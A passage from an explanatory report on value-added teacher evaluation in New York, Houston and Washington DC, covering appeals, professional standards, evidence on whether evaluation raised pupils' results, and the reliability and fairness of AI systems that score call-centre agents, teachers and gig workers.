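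The state continued to calculate the scores and send them to teachers as advice. Berlin (2015), in *Addition of Sections 30-2.14 and 30-3.17 to the Rules*, set out the replacement, a second, "transition" rating for each affected teacher. This rating left out the state's English and mathematics tests for grades three to eight and all state growth scores, and relied on the rest of the evaluation, mainly classroom observations and local measures. If this left no measure of pupils' performance, the district had to set a learning target for the class and measure it with a different test.

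Only the transition rating counted for tenure, dismissal and improvement plans, but the teacher's employment record and the information available to parents had to include both ratings, with an explanation. Parents could therefore still learn that a teacher rated "effective" for tenure and dismissal had also received an "ineffective" rating based on the suspended score.

In autumn 2015 the state had also created an appeal, which had not existed when Sheri Lederman received her score of 1. A teacher could use it after meeting three conditions, according to the state teachers' union, NYSUT:

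- The teacher's growth score that year was "ineffective".
- The teacher was "highly effective" on classroom observations or the equivalent part of the evaluation.
- The teacher's growth score the year before was "effective" or better.

These conditions suited a teacher who had one unlucky year. They excluded a teacher whose school kept assigning pupils with disadvantages that the model missed, because that teacher scored too low every year and never had the required good score from the previous year. The conditions concerned disagreement between ratings, so a teacher who met them did not have to find a fault in the calculation. A teacher who suspected a fault could not use this route without meeting the conditions.

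Teachers in New York had 20 days to appeal a state growth score. Under New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Challenges to State-provided growth scores*, the district replaced a score the state overturned with the result of a local learning target, but the teacher could get no higher than "developing", the second-lowest rating, for that part of the evaluation. If the district had set no such target, it left that part out. A district could not use a disputed evaluation in a dismissal hearing until the appeal ended, but it could still refuse tenure for other lawful reasons, including the teacher's performance.

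The state had not finished its review by 2018, when it proposed extending the moratorium through 2019–20, according to the New York State Education Department's *NYSED Proposes One-Year Extension of Transition Period for Annual Professional Performance Reviews* (2018).

### How far principals followed the scores

Some school systems kept the scores but left the final decision to principals. In New York City, low value-added scores led officials to flag 133 teachers who were due for a tenure decision. More than a third received tenure anyway, after principals and superintendents gave more weight to other evidence, according to Chalkbeat. But some principals had complained that the department was stopping them from granting tenure to teachers with low scores.

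Across New York State, few low growth scores led to a low overall rating. In 2013–14, 6 per cent of teachers with a state growth score were "ineffective" on it, according to the New York State Education Department's *Educator Evaluation Ratings Education Law §3012-c 2014-15*. Only 0.7 per cent of all teachers were "ineffective" overall, according to the department's *Educator Evaluation Ratings Education Law §3012-c 2013-14*. Many teachers had no state growth score, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

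Harris, Ingle and Rutledge (2014) studied thirty schools and found only a weak positive correlation between teachers' value-added scores and principals' informal opinions of them, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Trending Topic Research File*. The weak correlation does not show which measure was wrong, because noise in both would weaken it even if they measured the same quality.

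The same file summarises research by Goldring, Grissom and colleagues (2015), who concluded that data from high-quality lesson observations could help principals make staffing decisions. Observations also let a principal tell a teacher which part of a lesson went badly, which a value-added score does not show.

### What openness could and could not solve

Washington was more open about its model than Houston was. DC Public Schools' *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* explains how Mathematica adjusted for poverty, shared teaching and errors in earlier tests, and applied shrinkage. It covers the same year as the missing suffix, but readers could not have found the fault in it, because it described a sound method that the program did not implement correctly. The city made no substantive changes to the method the following year.

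Damian Betebenner and colleagues publish their code for calculating student growth percentiles as a free package for the statistical software R. A state can run the package, and an outside programmer can check it for mistakes or compare its output with that of a separately written program. But recalculating a particular teacher's score also requires the pupils' test records, which are confidential.

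Briggs and Domingue had the records and a full description of the Los Angeles model, so they could reproduce the main results, which Rothstein could not do in Houston. They could then measure how much the ratings depended on the model, but they could not settle which model to use.

Teachers were best placed to find the errors in New York City's class lists, because they knew which children they had taught and did not need to understand the statistics. Open code would not have corrected those errors. To catch both kinds of error, a system therefore has to give teachers their class lists before it calculates the scores, and give someone independent the code and the data afterwards.

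### The conditions that professional bodies set

Two professional associations published advice on value-added scores while states were still adopting them. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) neither endorsed nor rejected their use in judging teachers. It set these conditions:

- People with a high level of statistical expertise should develop the models and interpret the results.
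- Every score should come with a measure of its precision and a discussion of the model's assumptions and limits.
- Analysts should test how much the scores change under a different model.

The association also warned that studies supporting the scores came from districts where little depended on them. Once jobs are at stake, teachers may spend more time on test preparation, and the scores may predict pupils' progress less well.

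Critics often quote the American Statistical Association's 2014 statement on value-added models, which reported that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 per cent of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers. That range corresponds to teacher effects with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.37, so a teacher one standard deviation above average would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 54th and the 64th. The association cautioned against concluding that teachers have little effect. But because most of the variation comes from other influences, a model that leaves out even a small part of them can give a teacher a badly wrong score.

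In *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014), SAS welcomed the statement and said its models largely followed the recommendations. EVAAS does report a standard error with each score, but outsiders cannot fully test how the scores respond to different modelling choices while the code remains secret.

The American Educational Research Association was stricter. Its 2015 statement listed eight requirements and said that any material departure from them should rule out using the scores, according to VAMboozled!'s *Just Released*, a post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, who contributed to an early draft. In brief, the requirements were:

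1. The tests must be reliable and valid, and must measure what teachers taught across the full range of pupils' ability.
2. Separate evidence must support each claim that officials make from the scores.
3. Scores must use several years of data from enough pupils, and must include estimates of uncertainty.
4. The tests must be comparable over time, and officials should generally not use scores across a change of tests.
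5. Officials must not calculate scores for grades or subjects that lack validated tests.
6. Officials must never use the scores alone.
7. Officials and vendors must monitor the system's technical quality and its consequences.
8. Reports must state the errors in scores and ratings, including how often the cut-offs put teachers in the wrong category.

New York fell short of at least two of these. It rated teachers on a single year's growth, and it kept doing so when it introduced new tests in 2012–13.

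The association announced that most evaluations could not meet the requirements. Elias Walsh, a researcher at Mathematica, wrote in *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) that most models in use met them easily. They disagreed because Walsh counted a system as compliant if it used good tests, several years of data, margins of error and other measures, while the association also wanted proof that the scores supported each particular decision.

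Walsh also argued that the association should have held classroom observations to the same standard, since many schools rely on one visit by one principal and report no margin of error. Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* made a similar complaint. This criticism of the statement is fair and supports stricter conditions for every measure that can lead to a teacher losing a job, but it does not make value-added scores more accurate.

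### Houston and New York in 2026

Teachers can only partly check the ranking system that Houston now uses in place of EVAAS. A teacher can count the pupils who reached a growth target, but needs everyone else's figures to confirm the rank that determines the points.

New York has moved further from test scores. Under its 2024 law, districts negotiate new evaluation plans with their unions, and the plans must include classroom observations but need not include any measure of pupils' performance, according to NYSUT's *APPR/Teacher Evaluation*. Ratings run from 1 to 4 instead of from "ineffective" to "highly effective". Districts may grant tenure to teachers on probation regardless of their ratings. Previously, an "ineffective" rating in the final year of probation prevented it.

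The change is gradual. The state did not issue guidance for the new plans until March 2025, and later that year the union reported that the local in Cornwall, north of New York City, was just beginning to consider a switch. Districts that keep their old plans can still modify them, according to the New York State Education Department's *Implementation of Teacher and Principal Evaluation Systems*. Until 2032, teachers in neighbouring districts may therefore work under different rules about whether test results count.

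## Whether evaluating teachers this way improved schools

Reformers expected evaluation to help pupils by replacing weak teachers with better ones and by improving those who stayed through feedback and incentives. If either happened on a large scale, pupils' results should have risen after a state introduced its new system.

### Forty-four states compared

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, introduced major evaluation reforms. California, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Vermont and Wyoming did not. Bleiberg and colleagues used the different starting dates to estimate the reforms' effect. For example, if average mathematics scores rose by 0.03 standard deviations in a state after its reform, and by 0.02 over the same years in states without one, the estimated effect would be 0.01. This estimate is right only if the states would have followed similar paths without the reforms. Their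 results had moved together in the years before the reforms, which supports that assumption.

The researchers applied the method to English and mathematics results in grades three to eight, from nearly every school district, between 2009 and 2018. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero. In the published version, Bleiberg and colleagues could rule out an average gain as large as 0.017 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to just short of the 51st. They could also rule out a rise as large as 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation or college enrolment.

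The result held with controls for 19 other education policies and on a national test that carries no consequences for schools. States whose rules included seven or more of ten recommended features, such as several observations or bonuses, did no better than other states. The estimates are less certain for later years. Five years after a reform, the 2023 version could rule out only gains of 0.04 or more, so a small, slow benefit remains possible.

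Pupils' results improved in about half a dozen states and fell in another half-dozen, according to The Hechinger Report. Some of this variation would occur by chance. Bleiberg and colleagues also looked at six places that NCTQ had praised in 2018: Dallas, Denver, Newark, Washington, Tennessee and New Mexico. Results there rose by about 0.09 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in English. But NCTQ had chosen these places partly because their pupils were improving, so we can't tell from these figures whether evaluation caused the gains.

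The study does not refute Staiger and Kane's case for dismissing the lowest-scoring teachers, because states rarely did this. Simulations that Bleiberg and colleagues review suggest that dismissing the lowest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of new teachers would raise pupils' results by only 0.01 to 0.02. The study is not precise enough to reliably detect a gain at the lower end of that range.

### The Gates Foundation's seven sites

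The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded a more intensive attempt from 2009–10 in Hillsborough County, Memphis, Pittsburgh and four charter-school organisations. Each site rated teachers on structured lesson observations and a measure of pupils' growth, and agreed to use the ratings in hiring, training, pay and dismissal. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), an evaluation for RAND and the American Institutes for Research, compared these sites with similar ones outside the programme. By 2014–15, pupils' results and dropout rates were not dramatically better at the participating sites.

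*Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme cost $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million. High school English results improved in Pittsburgh and the charter schools, but the charter schools' mathematics results in grades three to eight got worse. An interim report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg, 2016), had been more hopeful. It found five of six achievement estimates moving upwards and suggested that the reforms might be about to produce results.

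The comparison makes the programme look weaker because three of the four states involved introduced their own evaluation rules during the same years. Many of the comparison schools were also evaluating teachers more strictly, so the study measured what the foundation's version added to the states' versions.

The sites also used their ratings cautiously. By the end, most rated only 1 to 2 per cent of teachers "ineffective", and they dismissed about 1 per cent for poor performance in 2015–16. Low-rated teachers became more likely to leave, but effective teachers were no more likely to stay. Bonuses did little to motivate teachers. In Hillsborough, 90 per cent of teachers agreed that outstanding teaching deserved extra pay, but only 32 per cent said their own pay system motivated them to improve.

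### Washington teachers on either side of a line

Washington's system, IMPACT, had far larger consequences for teachers. It scored each teacher from 100 to 400. In its first three years, the district dismissed anyone below 175. A teacher between 175 and 249 was rated "minimally effective" and had one year to improve or lose the job. A teacher at 350 or above got a bonus of up to $25,000, and a second such score in a row brought a permanent rise worth as much as $27,000 a year. The district dismissed an average of 3.8 per cent of its teachers a year under these rules.

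Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers just above and just below the cut-offs. For example, a mathematics teacher might score 2.0 out of 4 for value-added (half the total), 3.0 for observed lessons (35 per cent), 3.0 for contribution to the school (10 per cent) and 2.4 for the school's value-added (5 per cent). The weighted total is 247 out of 400, which puts the teacher's job at risk. With 2.1 for value-added, the total is 252 and the job is not at risk. Luck largely decides which side of the line such a teacher is on, which is unfair to the teacher but gives researchers something close to a random experiment.

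| Cut-off and year of rating | Effect on staying in the district | Effect on next year's score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of dismissal, 2009–10 | 3 to 6 points lower, not significant | No detectable change |
| Threat of dismissal, 2010–11 | 11 to 13 points lower | 12.6 points higher |
| Chance of a permanent rise, 2009–10 | 3 points higher, not significant | 10.9 points higher |

The threat of dismissal had no clear effect until the district began to dismiss teachers with two low ratings in a row. After that, about 31 per cent of teachers just below the line left voluntarily, compared with 20 per cent just above it. Teachers just below the line who stayed improved by 12.6 points, about half of what a new Washington teacher typically gained in three years.

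Some of that improvement may be because teachers who expected to do better the next year were more willing to stay and risk another low rating. Dee and Wyckoff thought teachers were unlikely to know how they would do, and argued that a district benefits even if this happened.

Kinder ratings from principals probably don't explain the threatened teachers' improvement. Observers from outside the school recorded almost the same improvement, and the teachers' value-added scores, which no observer can influence, also rose. The evidence on pay rises is weaker. The high-rated teachers improved only on measures that relied on someone's judgement, and the effect became smaller and statistically insignificant when the researchers looked only at teachers very close to the cutoff.

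The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), the US Department of Education's research-review service, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards. The paper lacked the information reviewers needed to check whether missing teachers or initial differences between the two groups could explain the results. Dee and Wyckoff had reported that the groups were broadly similar.

Later work found that the threat still had an effect after the district changed the system. Dee, James and Wyckoff (2019), in *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, studied ratings from 2012–13 onwards, when the district raised its standards and added a "developing" category. Teachers just below the "minimally effective" line were 11 percentage points more likely to leave, according to NCTQ's *More evidence that teacher evaluation works*. The researchers called the evidence that the remaining teachers improved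 "qualified".

The effect of the dismissal threat varied with teachers' race and experience. *Learning from teacher evaluations that work* (Blazar, 2025) summarised a study of ten years of IMPACT. In the early years, among teachers in their first four years of teaching, the district immediately dismissed close to 4 per cent of Black teachers and 1 per cent of white teachers. Under threat of dismissal, new white teachers improved by 0.6 standard deviations and experienced Black teachers by about 0.4, while new Black teachers did not improve. Blazar's explanation is that people respond to an incentive when they expect to succeed. The racial gap in dismissals and threats later narrowed but did not disappear.

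### Why Washington's results look better

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Bleiberg and colleagues compared pupils' results before and after reform. Dee and Wyckoff measured the scores of teachers who were all working under IMPACT, near cutoffs where the incentives changed abruptly. A system can change the behaviour of teachers near those cutoffs without noticeably raising the results of a whole district. Evidence about Washington's pupils comes from a separate study, which Dee and colleagues cite as finding that teachers who left because of low ratings were replaced by teachers who were much better at raising achievement.

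Washington also had most teachers observed five times a year, twice by expert teachers from outside the school, and provided coaches to help teachers meet the standards. Elsewhere, principals usually did the observations. Bleiberg and colleagues report that many principals were poorly prepared to give feedback across subjects and put the paperwork first because districts could monitor it. Some states changed their rules mainly to compete for federal money and changed little in schools.

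Washington had advantages that other districts could not copy by adopting its rules. The mayor controlled the schools, a new contract raised salaries substantially, and the city had a good supply of qualified applicants. Teachers who left after 2010–11 had an average evaluation score of 255 in their last year, while the new hires averaged 281 in their first. A rural district that dismisses its only physics teacher may not find a replacement.

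### Test scores or evaluation as a whole

Value-added scores were a small part of Washington's teacher evaluation system. About 83 per cent of general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, and observed lessons made up 75 per cent of their rating. Dee and Wyckoff's results did not change when they excluded the teachers who had a value-added score. For teachers with a score, the district later cut its weight in their rating from 50 to 35 per cent, then dropped it altogether in 2014–15 and 2015–16 while teachers adjusted to a new test.

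Studies of other cities also suggest that much of the improvement came from classroom observation. In Cincinnati, expert teachers and principals observed lessons and gave feedback, with few formal consequences, and the observed teachers' pupils made larger gains in mathematics but not in English. In a Chicago trial of a new evaluation system, English results improved in the first group of schools, but not in the second group, which started a year later.

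Rewards tied only to test scores did worse. Dee and Wyckoff describe an experiment in Nashville that offered randomly chosen mathematics teachers up to $15,000 if their pupils met ambitious targets. The offer had no detectable effect on results or how the teachers taught. Randomized trials of smaller rewards in New York City and a Texas suburb also failed to raise results. In nine schools near Chicago, conventional bonuses had no effect, but pupils made substantial gains when the researchers presented the bonus as money the teacher stood to lose, which is closer to a threat of dismissal than to a prize.

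### Teaching to the test and cheating

A teacher can raise a value-added score by drilling pupils on questions likely to appear on the test. Eric Taylor of Harvard University writes in a research review that many experiments found increases in the measures used to decide teachers' rewards, but that it is less clear whether pupils learned more. It is also unclear whether the higher value-added scores of Washington teachers threatened with dismissal reflect more learning.

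The national study found no gain on the low-stakes national test. However, its state results were already scaled to that test, so comparing the two would reveal little of any inflation in state scores.

More direct evidence on cheating is mostly reassuring about IMPACT. The best-known allegations about Washington's tests concerned years before the system began. Security firms that the district later hired found serious violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year, and excluding those teachers did not change Dee and Wyckoff's results. Dee and colleagues knew of no evidence of cheating in response to stakes for individual teachers, although studies had found it where the stakes applied to schools or pupils. However, investigators would have missed any cheating that left no traces. Some of Washington's school leaders also manipulated attendance and course records to meet school targets,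 but those records did not count towards teachers' ratings.

### Where teachers went and who wanted to join

Teachers could also avoid a value-added score by moving to a grade or subject without a state test. Dee and Wyckoff found no sign that a low or high rating led teachers to switch between tested and untested posts. Teachers in Washington, D.C. had a reason to stay in tested posts, since a top-rated teacher with a value-added score earned up to $10,000 more in bonus than a colleague without one. The finding covers only Washington teachers near the rating cut-offs, so it does not show whether teachers in general avoided tested grades, or what happened in districts that didn't pay the larger bonus.

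The effect on recruitment is clearer. A 2020 national study cited by Bleiberg and colleagues found that the reforms reduced the number of people training to teach but increased the number from more selective colleges. In Bleiberg and colleagues' own analysis of national surveys, the reforms reduced the share of teachers who were strongly satisfied with their jobs, felt secure in them or were satisfied with their pay. Salaries did not rise to compensate. These are effects of evaluation reform as a whole, and the surveys cannot separate the fear of a value-added score from the burden of more observations.

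### A noisy score or no score

Staiger and Kane argued for acting on noisy scores, assuming that a district would replace low scorers with reasonably good new teachers. Washington, D.C., came close to doing this, and the evidence there favours noisy scores over the old practice of rating nearly everyone satisfactory. Dee and Wyckoff accept that any such system will make objectionable mistakes about individual teachers, but they weigh those mistakes against the harm of keeping the weakest teachers for a whole career.

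Most states took on the expense and work of evaluating teachers without creating the conditions for it to benefit pupils. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that schools spend about $2 billion a year on evaluation, and they cite research finding that the administrative work takes up to 19 days per school year. Nearly every teacher still received a good rating, so the noisy scores led to few dismissals but also gave pupils little chance to gain.

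That comparison is about evaluation as a whole. Whether to use value-added scores is a narrower question, because a district without them can still observe lessons. Cincinnati's mathematics gains came from observation and feedback, and Washington's threat of dismissal worked on teachers who had no value-added score. None of these studies compared otherwise identical systems with and without value-added scores, so the scores' own contribution remains unknown.

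## How AI systems score workers

AI systems that score workers usually resemble the lesson observations that accompanied value-added scores more than the scores themselves. Software collects a record of someone's work, and a model compares it with a list of what good work should contain. A principal might see four lessons a year, while software can assess every lesson or phone call.

### From a recording to a judgment

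AI systems can judge workers from sound, video, text or activity logs. In *ClassMind* (2025), a research system for judging lessons, teachers upload a video of the lesson with slides and lesson plans. The system returns feedback based on a rubric, a written list of criteria such as how well the teacher questioned pupils and kept them engaged.

Some of the measures are simple counts. Education Next's *Next-Gen Classroom Observations, Powered by AI* describes TeachFX, an app that separates the teacher's voice from the pupils' and reports how much of the lesson each spent talking. It also reports wait time, the silence a teacher leaves for pupils to think.

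Other measures require interpretation. Sentiment analysis classifies speech as positive or negative from the words or the tone of voice. A language model can apply almost any written criterion. It receives a transcript, the criterion and instructions on the answer's format. It then calculates how probable each possible answer is and returns one, such as "pass" or a mark out of five. It can also give a written reason, but that reason may not be what determined the mark.

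The wording of a criterion can change whether a call passes. Suppose a customer rings about a late husband's will and begins to cry, and the agent waits quietly for twenty seconds before going on. A model may pass the call if the criterion is "showed empathy" and fail it if the criterion is "expressed sympathy in words". In the value-added equation, a computer estimates the weights from pupils' records. A scorecard for calls doesn't require this step, so its criteria and weights can be just what someone at the company thinks good work is.

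### From single calls to a rating

Suppose that an agent called Clarke takes 400 calls in a month and the software passes 340 of them, or 85 per cent, while the team averages 88 per cent. If the calls are independent of one another, the standard error of Clarke's pass rate is:

**√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points**

A supervisor who listened to 20 calls and passed 17 would report a pass rate of 85 per cent, with a standard error of 8 points. Scoring every call removes most of this sampling error, which also made teachers' value-added scores unstable.

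It does nothing about bias. Suppose Clarke is in fact exactly average, but the software mishears Clarke's accent and so wrongly fails 3 extra calls in every 100. Houston's old bands for teachers, applied to Clarke, would give these results:

| Calls scored | Standard error (points) | Gap of −3 ÷ standard error | Houston's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | −0.4 | No detectable difference |
| 400 | 1.8 | −1.7 | Below |
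| 1,200 | 1.0 | −2.9 | Well below |

The software's mistake would not have shown up in the supervisor's small sample, but over three months of complete data it looks like firm evidence against Clarke.

The employer then compares the pass rate with a target or with colleagues' rates and decides on a consequence, such as extra training, a smaller bonus, a lost promotion or a disciplinary meeting.

### Speech analysis in call centres

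In 2026, Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and estates, began using AI to score every customer call. According to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a news summary of a report in *The Guardian*, the software runs on an OpenAI model, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail. Managers use the results to evaluate staff, and the company uses the system partly to increase sales. One worker contrasted it with the old practice of occasionally listening in to check compliance.

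Co-op says the tool supports staff and does not make decisions. The score could still have a large influence, because the manager who decides has not heard most of the calls it is based on.

Some call scoring ignores what people say. Nurses on the advice line of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, get monthly scores for speed and activity and have to explain calls that last more than 15 minutes. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan source, reported this in *Kaiser Permanente implementing invasive AI surveillance of advice hotline nurses* (2026), based on interviews with seven current and former nurses. If the report is right, a nurse whose callers are old and seriously ill would look slow.

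### What the British call-centre study found

Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi have studied how such systems affect British call centres in telecommunications and finance. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. Of the agents surveyed, 81.3 per cent were under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis.

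The representatives reported that sentiment scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent. For example, an agent with a basic wage of £2,000 a month and up to £300 in variable pay could lose £120, or about 5 per cent of the maximum total.

Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and the software's developers told them that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Many representatives suspected that it also responded to tone and accent and put neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. In some call centres an agent could ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others this was difficult. Many managers seemed to understand little about how the software worked. Workers felt less negative about it where a manager could correct its mistakes.

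The study is good evidence that scoring is common in these call centres and that workers find it opaque, but it cannot settle several other questions:

- **How many workers AI scores.** The 81.3 per cent figure is for recording. It is not the share whose pay depends on a score. With 700 randomly chosen agents the sampling error would be only about 3 points either way, but people who answer a survey about monitoring may differ from those who ignore it.
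- **How much pay people lose.** The 40 per cent is the top of a range that union representatives described, and they are likely to hear about the worst cases. An average would need payroll records.
- **Whether the scores are wrong.** Nobody in the study compared the scores with expert judgments of the same calls. A drop could mean that the software is unfair, or that supervisors had been as generous as the principals who rated nearly every teacher satisfactory.
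- **Whether the right to a review makes workers happier.** Employers who allow reviews may treat their staff better in other ways too.

### Language models and performance reviews

Managers can also use a general-purpose chatbot to help write an appraisal. Melinda Garrick, an assistant principal at Pelham Lab High School in the Bronx, takes notes on what people say and do during a lesson, without judging it. According to GovTech, a trade publication, she then gives ChatGPT the notes and the Danielson rubric, a widely used description of good teaching, and ChatGPT suggests a rating. Garrick edits the final report, so a person still makes the decision.

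ChatGPT's suggested rating is based only on Garrick's notes, so it adds no new evidence about the lesson. If Garrick did not notice that two pupils at the back were lost, the suggestion cannot take that into account. A rating that matches the suggestion may look like the opinion of two judges, although only Garrick saw the lesson.

The main benefit is saved time. Edthena, an education company, offers a similar free tool called Observation Copilot, which turns a principal's notes into a draft that the principal can edit. A principal in Spokane, Washington, said the tool cut write-ups from two to three hours to 20 to 30 minutes, according to THE Journal's *Edthena Launches AI-Powered Classroom Observation Tool* (2025). In January 2026 Edthena added the Danielson rubric, as it announced in The Learning Counsel's *The Danielson Group and Edthena partner to help principals* (2026). If principals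 spent the saved hours visiting more lessons, ratings would become more reliable, since averaging four visits can roughly double the reliability of one. Approving drafts faster would not improve reliability.

Nobody has a reliable count of how common this is. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33 per cent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. A similar survey a year earlier found 41 per cent. AI use at work has not been shrinking, so the fall probably reflects different questions or respondents. HiBob, which sells personnel software, put the figure for AI informing pay rises at 50 per cent, according to The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). HiBob benefits if employers think their competitors already use such software.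 "Informing" could also mean anything from tidying a paragraph to ranking the staff.

### Ratings and deactivation on gig platforms

On gig platforms, customers usually rate the workers, and software processes the ratings. Uber's passengers give drivers one to five stars, and the company averages a driver's most recent ratings, up to 500 of them. A driver whose average stays below the local minimum can lose access to the app, which Uber calls deactivation.

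An average of 500 ratings has little sampling error, but it still reflects any prejudice among passengers. If 2 passengers in every 100 give one star instead of five because of a driver's accent, the average falls by 0.08 however many trips the driver makes. A driver who would have averaged 4.65 then averages 4.57, below a minimum of 4.60.

Platforms can also deactivate drivers when software detects signs of fraud. Uber said that its employees reviewed such cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for a group of drivers, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic.

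Pay on these platforms may depend on an algorithm even when nobody's rating changes. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes Oxford University research on 258 British drivers and 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, drivers' inflation-adjusted pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour, and the company's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. The researchers could establish this only because drivers had asked Uber for their own records and pooled them.

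### Recorded lessons

Multiverse, a British company that trains apprentices, uses an AI system called Compass to analyse its instructors' online lessons. Instructors say that it flags pauses, filler words and supposed digressions, and that constant analysis makes them anxious, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Now Rating Teachers at a UK Firm on Filler Words* (2026). The company says Compass gives development advice and makes no employment decisions.

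Multiverse (2026) also says that it hires, trains and evaluates all its coaches against a "Compass Framework", which covers industry expertise, planning with data, building trust and guiding learners. Its account of the framework does not mention the AI system, so the connection between them is unclear. If the managers who evaluate coaches can see the software's advice, the software could influence a coach's career without making any formal decision. A manager can learn little about most of the framework's four areas from a coach's filler words.

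Schools have generally been more cautious. An official of the Peninsula school district near Seattle built an AI coach called LessonLens because small schools lacked the coaching that larger ones had (Klein, 2026, *A Homegrown AI Coach Critiques Teachers on Their Lessons. How It's Working*). Teachers choose which recordings to upload. Cleveland Smith, a language arts teacher in the St. Vrain Valley district in Colorado, volunteered to use an AI tool as part of a formal evaluation. Smith wanted to know when pupils lost interest and suggested raised hands and eye contact as signs, but the tool did not identify any such moments (Education Week, 2025).

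Sibme, which sells software for lesson videos, advertises more than 17 kinds of report, including movement maps and sentiment tracking. Its sample question for an AI assistant is "Which teachers are struggling with small-group routines this semester?" A principal could use the answer to compare staff, even if the district bought the software for coaching. For formal ratings, Sibme proposes that AI suggest a score and a human set the final one. It concedes that the AI is not always right but calls it "always consistent". Consistency would reduce the disagreement between observers that the Gates-funded research found, but consistent errors would bias the scores.

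### Judging the work and inferring its effect

A value-added model estimates a teacher's effect from pupils' results, so its main difficulty is separating that effect from everything else that influenced the results. A model that scores a call transcript judges what the agent said, so the customer's life before the call matters much less, and the main difficulty is making sure the criteria describe good work.

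It can be unclear whether a teacher's silence is a sign of good teaching. TeachFX reports wait time as a clue to pupils' engagement, whereas Multiverse's instructors say that Compass flags their pauses. The same five-second pause could therefore count for a teacher in one system and against them in the other. Researchers tested value-added scores by checking whether pupils of high-scoring teachers later went to college and earned more. A call centre could similarly check whether customers of high-scoring agents had their problems solved and did not need to ring back.

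An employer that judges the work itself must also allow for its difficulty, especially when the score includes the customer's mood. Suppose Evans handles cancellations, where 70 per cent of calls across the company pass, and Dawes handles changes of address, where 95 per cent do. Evans passes 76 per cent and Dawes 92. Dawes looks far better on the raw figures, but Evans is 6 points above the company average for that type of call and Dawes is 3 below. An employer that compares raw pass rates repeats the mistake of judging teachers by their pupils' average marks.

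AI scores are easier to inspect in one important way, because an agent who disputes a failed call can play the recording to a manager, while a teacher had nothing comparable to replay. Correcting that call also doesn't change colleagues' pass rates, whereas correcting one teacher's EVAAS score could change other teachers' scores. But if the employer ranks agents against each other, a correction for one can still change the ranks of others.

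### When the scoring model changes

States usually changed their value-added models between school years and often published technical reports about them. An AI scoring system can change between two calls, because the employer rewrites a criterion or the vendor replaces the underlying model, and workers may not know. In a 2024 survey of telecoms and finance members of the Communication Workers Union, 79.3 per cent were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, according to CWU's *T&FS*.

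Suppose a new version of the AI system is stricter and lowers everyone's pass rate by 6 points. Clarke falls from 85 per cent to 79 and misses a fixed target of 80, although Clarke's work has not changed. Ranking workers would protect Clarke from that change, because everyone's rate falls by the same amount, but it would not help if the new version were harsher only on some accents. Small differences between versions can matter too, as Kersting and colleagues found with value-added models.

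The unexplained drops in scores that workers described to Pannini and Benassi could have come from a change in the scoring software, strict criteria or worse work. An employer can check whether the software is responsible by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. Since the work is identical, any difference in the scores comes from the software. No state could do this with a test, because it could not have last year's class take it again. But the employer must still have the recordings and access to the old version, which the vendor may have withdrawn if it runs the model on its own computers.

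## How consistent and fair AI scores of work are

AI scores vary for the same three reasons as value-added scores, and for one more, because a language model can give the same piece of work two different marks:

**score = lasting performance + real change in the period + luck in the sample of work + the model's own variation**

An AI score of someone's work has four parts. Lasting performance is how well the person usually works. Real change covers things like a bad month after a bereavement. The sample matters because the software may have scored only a few calls, and the agent may have happened to get easy or difficult customers. The last part covers anything in the score that would change if the employer ran the model again or had chosen an equally sensible model or wording of the instructions.

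Suppose these parts account for the following shares of the variation among agents' monthly scores in an invented call centre:

| Part of the score | Share |
|---|---|
| Lasting performance | 0.30 |
| Real change in the month | 0.15 |
| Luck in the sample of calls | 0.40 |
| The model's own variation | 0.15 |

The reliability is 0.30. If the vendor then removes all of the model's variation, the reliability rises only slightly:

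**0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.40) = 0.35**

The model now gives the same call the same mark every time, but its scores are a poor guide to which agents are better. Removing the luck in which calls are sampled, instead of the inconsistency in marking, would raise the reliability to 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.50.

A vendor that scores the same calls twice will make its system look much more consistent. The agent, month and calls are the same both times, so the two sets of scores correlate at 0.85 even before the improvement, and at 1 after it.

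Whether real change in a worker's performance counts as error depends on the decision. A bonus for March should reward good work in March, so the relevant reliability is 0.45. A decision to dismiss someone depends on how they will work in future, so the relevant reliability is 0.30.

### What scoring every call fixes

Suppose the shares in the table came from scoring 10 calls per agent, and the employer now scores all 400. The sampling share falls from 0.40 to 0.01, and the reliability becomes:

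**0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.15) = 0.49**

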